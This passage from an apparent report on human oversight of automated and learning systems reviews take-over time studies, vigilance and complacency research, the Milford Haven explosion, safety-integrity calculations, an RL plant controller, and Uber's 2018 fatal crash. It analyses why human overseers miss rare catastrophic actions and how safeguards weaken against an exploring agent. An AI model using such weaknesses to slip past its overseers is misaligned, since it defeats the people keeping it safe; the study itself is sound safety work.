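A symmetrical bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put only about 0.05% of drivers beyond 7 seconds, so ignoring the skew would understate the number of late drivers about twentyfold. The share of late drivers also grows faster than the mean. If a distracting task raised the mean by a third, to 3.6 seconds, and the standard deviation rose in proportion, to 1.7 seconds, almost 5% of drivers would need more than 7 seconds, instead of 1%.

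This illustration uses an assumed curve and does not estimate how often drivers crash. Some drivers who respond late would avoid a crash by luck, and some who respond promptly would steer into another car. Zhang and colleagues say their data can't support crash estimates or a general rule for a safe time budget.

The published averages also omit some of the worst cases, because researchers had no take-over time to record when a driver did not react at all. A sleeping driver may not respond however much time is allowed, and we cannot estimate how common non-responders are from a curve fitted only to drivers who responded.

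The slowest responses matter especially when an overseer has to succeed every time. An overseer who is late 1% of the time would probably fail at least once in 100 requests, as with the 99% catch rate worked out earlier.

### Looking at the hazard and not acting

Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers with a heavy mental workload or very little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. A short take-over time can even indicate danger, because it usually occurs when the driver has to swerve around something. Take-over requests that indicated where the hazard was did not make drivers respond faster, but they may still have helped them choose the right manoeuvre.

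Researchers call a malfunction that gives the driver no warning a silent failure. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes it from a system limitation, a known weakness that the car's manual may describe, such as sensors that can miss an object in the lane. A driver may have to notice either one without a warning or a request to take back control.

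In comparisons within the same study, drivers took longer to take back control when they got no request to do so. Across all the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected, drivers without a request were faster, averaging 2.40 seconds against 2.75 with one. This is probably because many of them had the job of watching the road, while many of the drivers who got a request were busy with something else. Comparisons within the same study remove much of that difference.

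Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested whether drivers would step in when a car that had driven well for half an hour failed to respond to an obstacle. Their three test-track experiments involved 106 drivers. In two of these, with 76 drivers, an operator in the back seat controlled a real car to imitate automation. The participants' job was to supervise.

The researchers told the participants to watch continuously and to step in whenever necessary, and gave objects in the lane as an example of something the system might not handle. Sixty of the 76 participants had detailed classroom training, and the rest had written instructions. Anyone who looked away for too long or too often got a reminder. Drivers in one group also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

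After following another car for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h, the participants came upon a garbage bag or an inflatable car in their lane. It came into view about 11 seconds before they would reach it, but the car in front then hid it again until swerving aside with about 3 seconds left. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it, even though the researchers had described this type of danger to them beforehand. As overseers, the group had a miss rate of 28%. With so few drivers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%, but even 19% would be far too high for a guard against catastrophic actions.

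The short intervention window explains part of this. Three seconds is close to the average take-over time in simulators, and a driver who first moves after 2.7 seconds has almost no time left to steer. But some drivers hit the object without ever putting their hands on the wheel. Pipkorn and colleagues found from the videos that drivers who crashed were generally later at every stage, from the first sign of surprise to steering and braking. Drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel did no better than those who did not.

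The drivers' own accounts suggest that they crashed because they wrongly expected the automation to act. Almost all of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected this, and 77% said they had not realised that they needed to act, or had realised it too late. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. However, the researchers asked about trust after the event, and drivers who had just hit an obstacle may have reported high trust because it was an easy way to explain the crash.

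Drivers also did not act earlier when they noticed the danger earlier. The inflatable car, which was larger, surprised them sooner than the garbage bag did, but they put their hands on the wheel and steered at about the same time for both. Many of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road in the preceding half hour, so waning attention, which researchers have studied over longer periods in plant operators, may also have contributed.

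A warning helped greatly. In a later experiment with the same kind of event, Pipkorn had the car issue a take-over request before the obstacle appeared, and nobody crashed. In a separate study on public roads, Pipkorn found that drivers looked at the road less than in manual driving for up to 15 seconds after a request, because they also looked at the instrument panel and elsewhere. An early request gives drivers time for these glances before they have to respond to a hazard.

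But a car can request help only if it detects that it is about to reach its limits. The garbage bag was dangerous because the automation was supposed to have missed it. A learning agent about to try an unfamiliar action may also fail to detect the danger, and so not request help. Its overseer would then be in the same position as the drivers in Victor's experiment, not those in Pipkorn's.

### From simulators to roads

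Simulators let researchers stage dangerous events without endangering anyone, unlike road tests such as Uber's in 2018, in which a pedestrian died. Almost all the evidence on take-over time comes from simulators, and only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues analysed used a real car.

Drivers may take more risks in a simulator because they know that a crash can't hurt them. Pipkorn adds that they may lack the visual and motion cues they normally use to judge whether an obstacle is stationary and how the car is responding. Although drivers will still know that the traffic isn't real, researchers can make the simulation more realistic. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, for example, recorded how two commercial driver-assistance systems behaved on a winding country road and used the recordings to program a simulated car that drifts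 into the oncoming lane on a bend.

Take-over times in the meta-analysis did not clearly differ between simpler and more elaborate simulators, but they may differ in real cars. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 take-overs reported by four manufacturers, less than half the meta-analysis average of 2.72 seconds. The two groups of drivers may have differed in training and in how closely they were watching the road, so the gap does not show that simulators more than double take-over time.

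Repetition makes drivers look quicker than they would be in a real emergency. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part under more than one condition, and drivers are about a second faster the second time they take over. Anticipating the request shortens the response by about another half second. On the road, a driver may go months without a failure and then face one without notice. An overseer who can't accept even one catastrophe has to succeed the first time, so the slower first response is the relevant one. The improvement with repetition also supports rehearsal, and Zhang and colleagues recommend training drivers to take over rather than inventing new kinds of warning.

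Drivers may respond more slowly in simulators because they perceive little risk, but practice makes them respond faster, so no simple correction can convert 2.7 seconds into an estimate for real roads. Zhang and colleagues are more confident in the direction of the effects than in the exact number of seconds.

### How much time to give the driver

Liang and colleagues treat the time budget as something a designer has to choose, and express it as a sum:

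time budget = take-over time + takeover buffer

The takeover buffer is the time the driver has left after the first control input to steady the car and finish the manoeuvre. One estimate of a good buffer subtracts the typical takeover time from the recommended time budget in each of ten studies. The average buffer was 6.00 seconds and the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds, so most of a recommended budget comes after the driver's first input.

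This estimate depends heavily on which budgets the researchers tested. In eight of the ten studies, the recommended budget was the longest one tested or longer. Several compared only two budgets, such as 4 and 7 seconds, and recommended the longer. The 6-second average shows that drivers benefit from extra time, but it does not establish how much time they need.

A buffer based on averages also shrinks for slow drivers. Liang and colleagues describe an experiment in which drivers needed a buffer of at least 4 seconds to stay within a preset collision rate. Under the lognormal curve assumed earlier, a budget of 8.65 seconds (2.65 plus 6.00) would leave about 8% of drivers with less than 4 seconds after their first input, but only about 0.3% would make no input before it ran out. Counting only the drivers who never respond in time would therefore miss most of those with too short a buffer.

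A budget can also be too long. If a request comes long before any visible problem, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues expect results to improve as the budget grows, then decline gradually once it is longer than needed, but they have not yet quantified this effect. They propose that the car predict each driver's take-over time, for example from posture and gaze, and adjust the budget accordingly. The prediction would have to work for the slowest drivers, who are the hardest to learn about because they are rare.

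The car's sensors also limit how much warning the driver can get. At 130 km/h a car covers 36 metres a second, so it has to detect an obstacle about 360 metres ahead to give the driver 10 seconds' warning. Designers have to decide what the car does by itself when it can't detect an obstacle that early.

The 2023 version of *UN Regulation No. 157* sets rules for cars that keep themselves in lane without supervision at up to 130 km/h. It applies to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. According to the United Nations treaty record, the regulation took effect in January 2021. Its original limit was 60 km/h.

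For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue its request early enough to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. For an unplanned one, such as roadworks, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. The car keeps driving while it waits, and must make the request more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver does not take over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it slows to a standstill with its hazard lights on. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting this manoeuvre, except after a severe failure, when it may start at once.

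The 10 seconds do not guarantee that the driver has that long before a crash. If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or swerve without waiting for the driver. It must also keep checking that the driver is in the seat and available, using signs such as blinking or head movements, and ask the driver to take over if it can't confirm this.

In the earlier illustration, one driver in 1,000 had not responded after 10 seconds. Under this regulation, that driver's car would normally start to slow down. At 130 km/h it would cover about 360 metres in those 10 seconds and at least another 160 metres while braking at the intended maximum of 4 metres per second squared. Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous, but it makes the outcome depend much less on how quickly the slowest driver responds.

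In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Some of the systems they cover still rely on a person to take over, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company Autocrypt. Such a car must check that the person is ready before it hands over control, and bring itself to a safe state if nobody responds. One of the two legal instruments, a draft UN regulation, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the participating governments on 30 July, and they have six months to object.

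## Operators supervising automated industrial plants

Drivers often have only seconds to take over from a failing car. Operators of refineries, chemical works and power stations may have minutes or hours, along with specialist training and displays built for the job. They are still prone to out-of-the-loop performance, the decline that comes from monitoring automation instead of doing the task, so shortage of time is not the only limit on human intervention.

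In a typical plant, a control computer reads sensors for temperature, pressure, flow and liquid level, and adjusts valves to keep each reading close to a target. Operators in a control room watch the readings, respond to alarms, and work a valve or pump by hand when the computer cannot control the process. Most of this automation follows fixed rules and does not learn.

### The ironies of automation

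*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gave the classic explanation of why monitoring makes people worse at taking over. Bainbridge starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which often include handling abnormal situations. The hardest work is therefore left to people the designer considered unreliable.

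Manual skill fades without use, especially the feel for how far to move a control and when. An experienced operator can change a process with few actions and have it settle smoothly at the new level, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. After a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one, and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. Operators also need more skill than usual when they take over, because they do so mainly when something is already wrong.

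Operators also lose their knowledge of the plant, because people learn how a process behaves largely by controlling it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

Operators also need a current mental picture of the process, which consists more of predictions and decisions about it than of raw readings. In manually controlled plants, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to build this picture. An operator who has to step in immediately must make decisions with much less information.

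Monitoring for rare faults is difficult. Bainbridge, citing laboratory research on vigilance, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore need alarms to detect faults, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

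A computer may decide faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria. The operator then can't check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the designer installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, the operator also has little basis for judging the results. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task".

A learning agent makes the operator's task even harder because its purpose is to find actions that people would not have chosen. But it is sometimes much easier to judge whether an action is dangerous than how good it is. In the Atari experiment, for example, the overseers could see a paddle nearing the bottom of the screen without knowing the best way to play Pong.

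For failures that develop within seconds and without warning, Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

Bainbridge cited the vigilance research of Norman Mackworth, who began it in the 1940s to find out why radar operators missed signals. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank clock face for two hours in small steps, one a second. Twelve times in each half hour the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key when they saw it. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and the miss rate rose little after that.

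Bainbridge's half-hour limit therefore roughly describes an early drop in detection. Even at the end, people still caught almost three quarters of the signals. But a person who caught catastrophic actions at that 74% rate would have only about a 5% chance of catching ten in a row.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects, a task resembling the X-ray screening of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The volunteers gave up the search sooner when targets were rare.

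Later experimenters let people correct their previous answer, and in some tasks this removed much of the tendency to miss targets more often when they were rare. Some misses are evidently hasty key presses by people who had seen the target or were about to. But rare targets remained hard to find in other tasks, and an overseer cannot correct an approval that takes effect at once.

Neither experiment involved a plant or a learning agent, but the effect of rarity matters for overseeing both. In Pong, catastrophic attempts became about 600 times rarer as the agent learned. An overseer's miss rate measured early in training, when dangerous actions are common, may therefore underestimate the rate later, when they are rare. The danger in Pong was much easier to see than a tool in a cluttered image, so the figures from the search task do not apply directly to Pong.

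### Trusting automation that usually works

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) distinguishes declining vigilance from complacency, in which operators trust the automation too much to check it properly. Complacency is most likely when the automation is highly reliable.

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh demonstrated this in 1993 with volunteers who performed flight tasks by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers detected about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when its reliability alternated between high and low. This effect would be hard to use in a real plant. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it.

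Reliable automation can also hide signs of a fault. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine until it could no longer do so. The crew had not noticed the engine problem, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before they regained control. Bainbridge had observed that automatic control can conceal a fault until it is beyond control, and recommended that automatic systems fail obviously.

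People tend to trust warning systems in the same way. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit tried to take off with the wing flaps and slats wrongly set, and the plane crashed, killing all but one person on board. The crew had not checked the settings themselves, and the automatic warning they relied on did not work.

### Losing track of the situation

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is happening, understanding of what it means, and ability to anticipate what comes next. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested whether automation reduces this awareness and whether the loss slows people down when the automation fails.

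Their volunteers made navigation decisions about a car journey with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend a choice. The researchers compared five arrangements:

- the person decided alone
- the system recommended and the person decided
- the system acted if the person agreed
- the system acted unless the person vetoed it
- the system decided alone

The system then failed, and the volunteers had to make the decisions themselves.

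People who had worked with more automation generally understood the situation less well and took longer to decide after the failure, although they could still report the basic facts. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was that people had passively received information instead of working it out themselves. This suggests that showing an overseer more data may not help if the overseer has no reason to think about it.

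Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe a broader test, their group's 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. The tasks included process control, aviation and air traffic control, and most participants were students. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, then calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking of the results. A value of +1 means the results always rose with automation, and −1 means they always fell.

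| Measure | Number of experiments | Average rank correlation with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The researchers named this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The correlations measure how consistent the direction of the effect was, not how much worse people performed, so they can't be used to estimate a miss rate.

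The loss seemed greatest when automation went beyond presenting and analysing information to choosing actions, which a learning agent does by definition. In experiments where automation chose actions, the correlation for performance after a failure was −0.90. Only two of those experiments measured performance after a failure, so the figure gives weak support for a precise threshold.

It is also uncertain how far results from students apply to professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied licensed nuclear operating crews following realistic procedures in a full-scale control-room simulator, with different amounts of automation. With more automation, the crews' situation awareness rose and their handling of failures did not get worse.

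Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, because the failure was a valve that did not close, while the computerised procedures kept working. Reliable help with a broken valve might well improve performance. The study measured awareness by asking crews which readings were important, not what their current values were, and eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

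The objection about the valve matters most for a person overseeing an agent, because the overseer is there in case the agent makes a bad choice. The relevant evidence therefore comes from failures of the automation itself. Wickens and colleagues still accept that the size of the lumberjack effect in real workplaces is an open question.

### Keeping operators partly active

If passivity causes much of the loss, giving operators part of the work should reduce it. Kaber and Endsley tested this with 30 students, who had to eliminate coloured boxes on a screen before they reached the centre. Kaber and Endsley compared ten ways for a person and a computer to share the work of monitoring, planning, choosing actions and carrying them out. In some of the 10-minute trials, the automation failed three times, and the students had to work by hand for a minute.

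An operator can be busy and still lose track of a system's current state. Students recovered faster, and did more afterwards, if they had been carrying out the actions themselves one at a time than if they had been lining up targets for the computer to process. This was apparently because students who lined up targets were thinking about future targets and not the present state of the screen.

The awareness results were partly the opposite. Students understood priorities and progress better when they did not have to choose the strategy alone, perhaps because they had more time to look at the targets. The 2014 meta-analysis ranked all the levels in this experiment from least to most automated and found almost no overall relation between automation and performance after a failure. Performance after a failure depended instead on which part of the work the person kept.

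*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) describes a flight simulation in which the computer found and identified a target. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation, where they kept control over releasing the weapon, than under full automation.

Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for extreme situations rather than specific responses. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this idea, arguing that procedures and automation would seldom work without people's ability to vary what they do.

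There is therefore a reasonably good case that keeping people active reduces the loss, but not that it prevents it. The meta-analysis found no level of automation low enough to give the routine benefits without the risk. Giving operators work also uses labour that automation was meant to save, and when a learning agent acts quickly, a person could carry out only a tiny share of its actions.

### Five hours at Milford Haven

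On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Lightning started a fire, and staff shut down most of the connected units during the morning. They kept running only the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. About five hours after the trouble began, it released some 20 tonnes of flammable liquid and vapour, which exploded.

According to *Explosion et incendies*, a Belgian government note on the accident by Direction risques chimiques, the dangerous sequence began routinely, when a low liquid level caused several valves to close automatically. When the level recovered, one valve stayed shut although the control room display showed it as open, and liquid kept flowing into a vessel with no outlet.

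According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the report of an investigation by the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), liquid could leave the full vessel only through the pressure relief system. That system led to the flare, the tall burner where a refinery disposes of unwanted gas. The flare system could not handle so much liquid, and a pipe at one of its drums broke. The escaping cloud ignited about 110 metres away.

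Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire* reports that the operators tried to open the valve, but the display showed it as already open. When they eventually realised that something was wrong, they tried to vent the excess to the flare, which was already overloaded. The accident injured 26 people, and rebuilding cost about £48 million. It might have killed many on a working day, when more staff would have been on site.

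In principle, the operators could have found the blockage without relying on the valve display. More liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it, so the valve could not be open and working normally. But the screens gave no overview that made this imbalance easy to see. HSE also criticised poor maintenance, a change to the plant that nobody had properly assessed, and the decision to keep the unit running when the staff should have shut it down.

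Alarms made the diagnosis harder. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators faced 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds. Reading and judging them at just 10 seconds each would have taken about 46 minutes of work, but the operators had only 22 minutes between them. Under current industry guidance, one operator can manage at most about ten alarms in the ten minutes after an upset.

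The operators had five hours, which was ample time to shut down the unit. In the NRC's formula, their failure to do so falls mostly under P<sub>c</sub>, the chance of error despite enough time, although the alarm flood eventually left them too little time as well. Liquid kept entering the vessel during those hours, and more time would have helped only if something had led the operators to doubt the display or give up on keeping the unit running.

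The operators in this accident were working hard but had been given false information, so it was not a pure case of out-of-the-loop performance. A person who oversees an agent through a faulty display may likewise approve the wrong action, however long they take to decide.

### How much credit engineers give an operator

Safety engineers do not assume that an operator will always respond correctly to an alarm. In layer-of-protection analysis, they estimate how often a dangerous event will start, then multiply by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed:

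accidents per year = starting events per year × P<sub>1</sub> × P<sub>2</sub> × …

Each P is a safeguard's probability of failure on demand. The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, so an alarm does not count as a separate safeguard if it relies on the same sensor whose failure caused the problem.

A trained operator who responds to a clear alarm usually counts as a safeguard with a failure probability of 0.1. This figure applies only if the operator has a specific, practised action to take and enough time to take it. The usual minimum is 10 minutes for a simple action, though some companies require 20 or 30. This time must cover noticing the alarm, diagnosing the problem and acting, with enough left for the process to respond.

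An operator who fails one time in ten is far too unreliable to guard against catastrophic actions. That operator has about a 35% chance of stopping ten dangerous events in a row, and about 3 chances in 100,000 of stopping 100. A 95% chance of stopping all 100 would require a failure rate about 200 times lower.

Engineers close much of this gap with automatic trips, which shut down equipment or close valves when a reading crosses a fixed limit. A trip normally has its own sensor, logic and valve, separate from the ordinary control system, so that one fault cannot disable both. The international standards rank trips by their probability of failure on demand:

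| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |

Suppose a valve sticks shut once in ten years, the operator fails one time in ten, and the trip fails one time in 100. The expected accident rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 per year, or once in 10,000 years. That rate may meet a company's limit for tolerable risk, but it does not rule out a catastrophe. If 1,000 such units ran for 30 years, the expected number of accidents would be about three.

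The calculation also relies on dangerous events being rare. Suppose a trip breaks unnoticed once in 100 years on average, and engineers test it every year. It is then broken about 0.5% of the time, so an event that occurs once a decade will rarely coincide with a broken trip. If a learning agent drives the plant towards the limit every day, it will reach that limit within a day of the trip breaking. With no other safeguard, an accident would happen about once a century, compared with once in 2,000 years for the once-a-decade event. A safeguard designed for occasional faults can therefore be much weaker against an agent that explores.

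### A learning controller on a distillation column

In early 2022, the Japanese control-systems company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let a reinforcement learning controller run a distillation column at a real chemical plant for 35 consecutive days. The column separates liquids by their boiling points. Operators had worked its valves by hand, because conventional automatic control could not keep the product within specification and the liquid at the right level while making full use of waste heat. Changes in the weather made this balance harder.

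Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming. It learned its control policy on a plant simulator rather than in the column, where trial and error might have caused an accident. Engineers checked the controller before connecting it to the plant. ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the JSR business, adopted it for regular use in 2023, after about a year of operation. The companies reported that steam use and carbon dioxide emissions were about 40% lower than under manual control.

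In an automated plant, a controller sends its commands through the ordinary control system, and operators can switch a valve back to manual if they dislike what the controller is doing. Interlocks, which include automatic trips, can override both the controller and the operators when a reading crosses a hard limit. Operators therefore have a chance to correct poor control before the interlocks act, but they are not the last defence against an explosion.

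The trial is good evidence that a learned controller can do useful work in a plant, but much weaker evidence about whether human intervention can prevent catastrophic actions during learning. Because training took place in simulation, operators did not have to catch many exploratory mistakes. The run was also short by the standards of industrial safety. Even with no dangerous event in 35 days, the true rate could have been as high as one every 12 days (at 95% confidence, if such events occur independently at a constant rate). A year without one would lower that limit to about one every four months.

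The first operators to supervise the controller had an advantage because they had run the column by hand. As Bainbridge pointed out, their successors will not have that experience unless someone arranges it. A period of manual control in each shift would preserve the skill, but during that time the plant would lose some of the energy savings for which the company installed the controller.

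## The safety driver in Uber's fatal test of 2018

Yokogawa's controller learned in a simulator before it ran a real column. Companies developing self-driving cars use simulators too, but they also test unfinished software on public roads, with a safety driver at the wheel to catch its mistakes. On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road.

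The safety driver, whom Uber called the operator, was an overseer in much the same sense as in the Atari experiments. Unlike the Atari agents, the car was not trying out random actions, but a system under development is bound to make errors, and Uber used the test drives to find them. Operators had to watch the road and the system, keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. They also had to record unusual events on a tablet.

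### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's sensor and camera data. About 6 seconds before impact, the operator looked down towards a phone.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
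| 5.2 | The system classifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 | It classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | It switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" |
| 2.6 | It classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that the bicycle will continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it |
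| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path and calculates that a collision is imminent |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The sensors detected Herzberg early, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software also discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their own lane.

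### How much time there was

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. The longer estimate starts 5.6 seconds before impact, when nothing blocked the view of her. The shorter one starts at 3.9 seconds, when the car came out of a curve, because drivers in a curve do not usually look beyond the lanes ahead.

The intervention window may have been almost a second longer than that. The NTSB seems to have allowed the full 2.1 seconds that the car needed to stop, but a braking car covers only about half as much ground in that time as a car at constant speed. With the grip that police measured at the site, the car could have stopped from 44 mph in about 21 metres, a distance it covered in 1.1 seconds at that speed. Slowing down might also have been enough, since it would have given Herzberg more time to walk clear.

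The average take-over time in simulator experiments, 2.7 seconds, falls within this window. An attentive operator with hands and feet in position should be faster. Automotive Fleet reported that Google's trained test drivers took an average of 0.84 seconds to respond when their cars signalled them to take over. But Uber's operator would have had to spot the danger without a signal.

The operator failed to meet the time condition almost entirely because of late detection. The operator looked up about 4.6 seconds after the radar first detected Herzberg, and turned the wheel about a second later. That was a quick response, but when the operator looked up, it was already too late for even an instant response to stop the car.

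Even an attentive operator might have waited for the car to act, as some drivers did on Victor's test track. Uber's operators had reason to trust the cars, which had driven this route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times. Uber also expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, and an operator who waited to be sure of that would have used up some of the time left to prevent it.

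### What the design left to the operator

Uber limited the system's braking to 7 metres per second squared, about three quarters of the car's maximum, and the braking force had to build up gradually. If avoiding a collision required more than these limits allowed, the system did not brake for one second. During that second it checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over.

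If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked. If not, it sounded an alarm and began to slow gently, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

Uber introduced the pause because false alarms would have made the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. It accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, and relied on the operator to catch the misses. But the system did not tell the operator when the pause began, and the alarm that followed came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to act on.

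Removing the pause alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. When the pause began, the car was roughly 22 metres from her. A rough calculation suggests that if the car had started braking then, within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because the braking force built up slowly.

The Volvo that Uber had modified came with collision warning and automatic braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving, because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and because the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

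Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. Even with no response from the driver, the simulated car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably optimistic. But in a separate track test with a dummy, the standard car also either avoided the collision or slowed considerably.

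A warning 2.5 seconds before impact might not have been enough for this operator. Earlier in the trip, she took control 3 seconds after the system signalled that it was about to disengage. Volvo's automatic braking would therefore have been more useful than its warning.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one behind the wheel and one recording events on a laptop. After a tablet made recording easier, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

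The NTSB regarded the second person as a safeguard who could spot hazards and remind the driver to stay on task. If two people each independently looked away 34% of the time, as this operator did, both would be looking away about 12% of the time. Having someone else in the car might also discourage a driver from watching a phone. But a passenger who sees a hazard first has to alert the driver, which also takes time.

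### The operator's lapse and the company's

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash. The operator's phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. The operator spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards it, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds on the same section of road where the crash later happened. Uber banned phone use at the wheel, and the operator had completed at least three weeks of training. Investigators found no sign of fatigue. They concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

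The investigators also concluded that such prolonged distraction is a typical effect of automation complacency, and that Uber had not taken effective steps against it. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even with so few checks, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. The operator in the crash had a clean record and had earned a performance award a few months earlier.

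Both conclusions can be true. The operator broke a rule that an attentive person could have kept, but a company that relies on overseers has to plan for how they behave after months of uneventful driving. Uber had ample warning from 18 known violations. Still, one crash is not enough to estimate how often safety drivers miss dangers, and streaming a television show is a more deliberate lapse than the gradual decline in attention that Mackworth measured. The crash is stronger evidence against leaving an overseer unsupervised than against using one at all.

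Arizona also relied on the operator. An order issued 17 days before the crash required companies testing cars with nobody inside to state in writing that the cars could bring themselves to a safe condition, but companies that kept a person in the car did not have to submit anything.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

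| Change | Does it rely less on the person? |
|---|---|
| The software allows for people crossing anywhere, and remembers an object's path when its classification changes | Yes |
| The car brakes in an emergency without a pause, even if it can only soften the impact | Yes |
| Volvo's warning and automatic braking stay on | Yes |
| The top speed is 25 mph instead of 45 | Partly: the person has more time, and a collision does less harm |
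| A camera sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and alerts a supervisor | No, but it checks the person's attention |
| Each car carries two people | No, but it adds a second person |
| Drivers spend at most 4 hours per shift at the wheel, with a break after 2 | No |

When Uber simulated the crash with its updated software, the car recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The engineers already knew what had gone wrong, so the simulation is good evidence that they had fixed those faults but weak evidence about faults they had yet to discover.

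The lower speed also made the other changes easier. At 25 mph, the car can stop in about 7 metres, a third of the distance it needs at 44 mph. Uber reported that removing the pause had not led to more false alarms, but it had tested this only at speeds up to 25 mph.

### Safety drivers in 2025 and 2026

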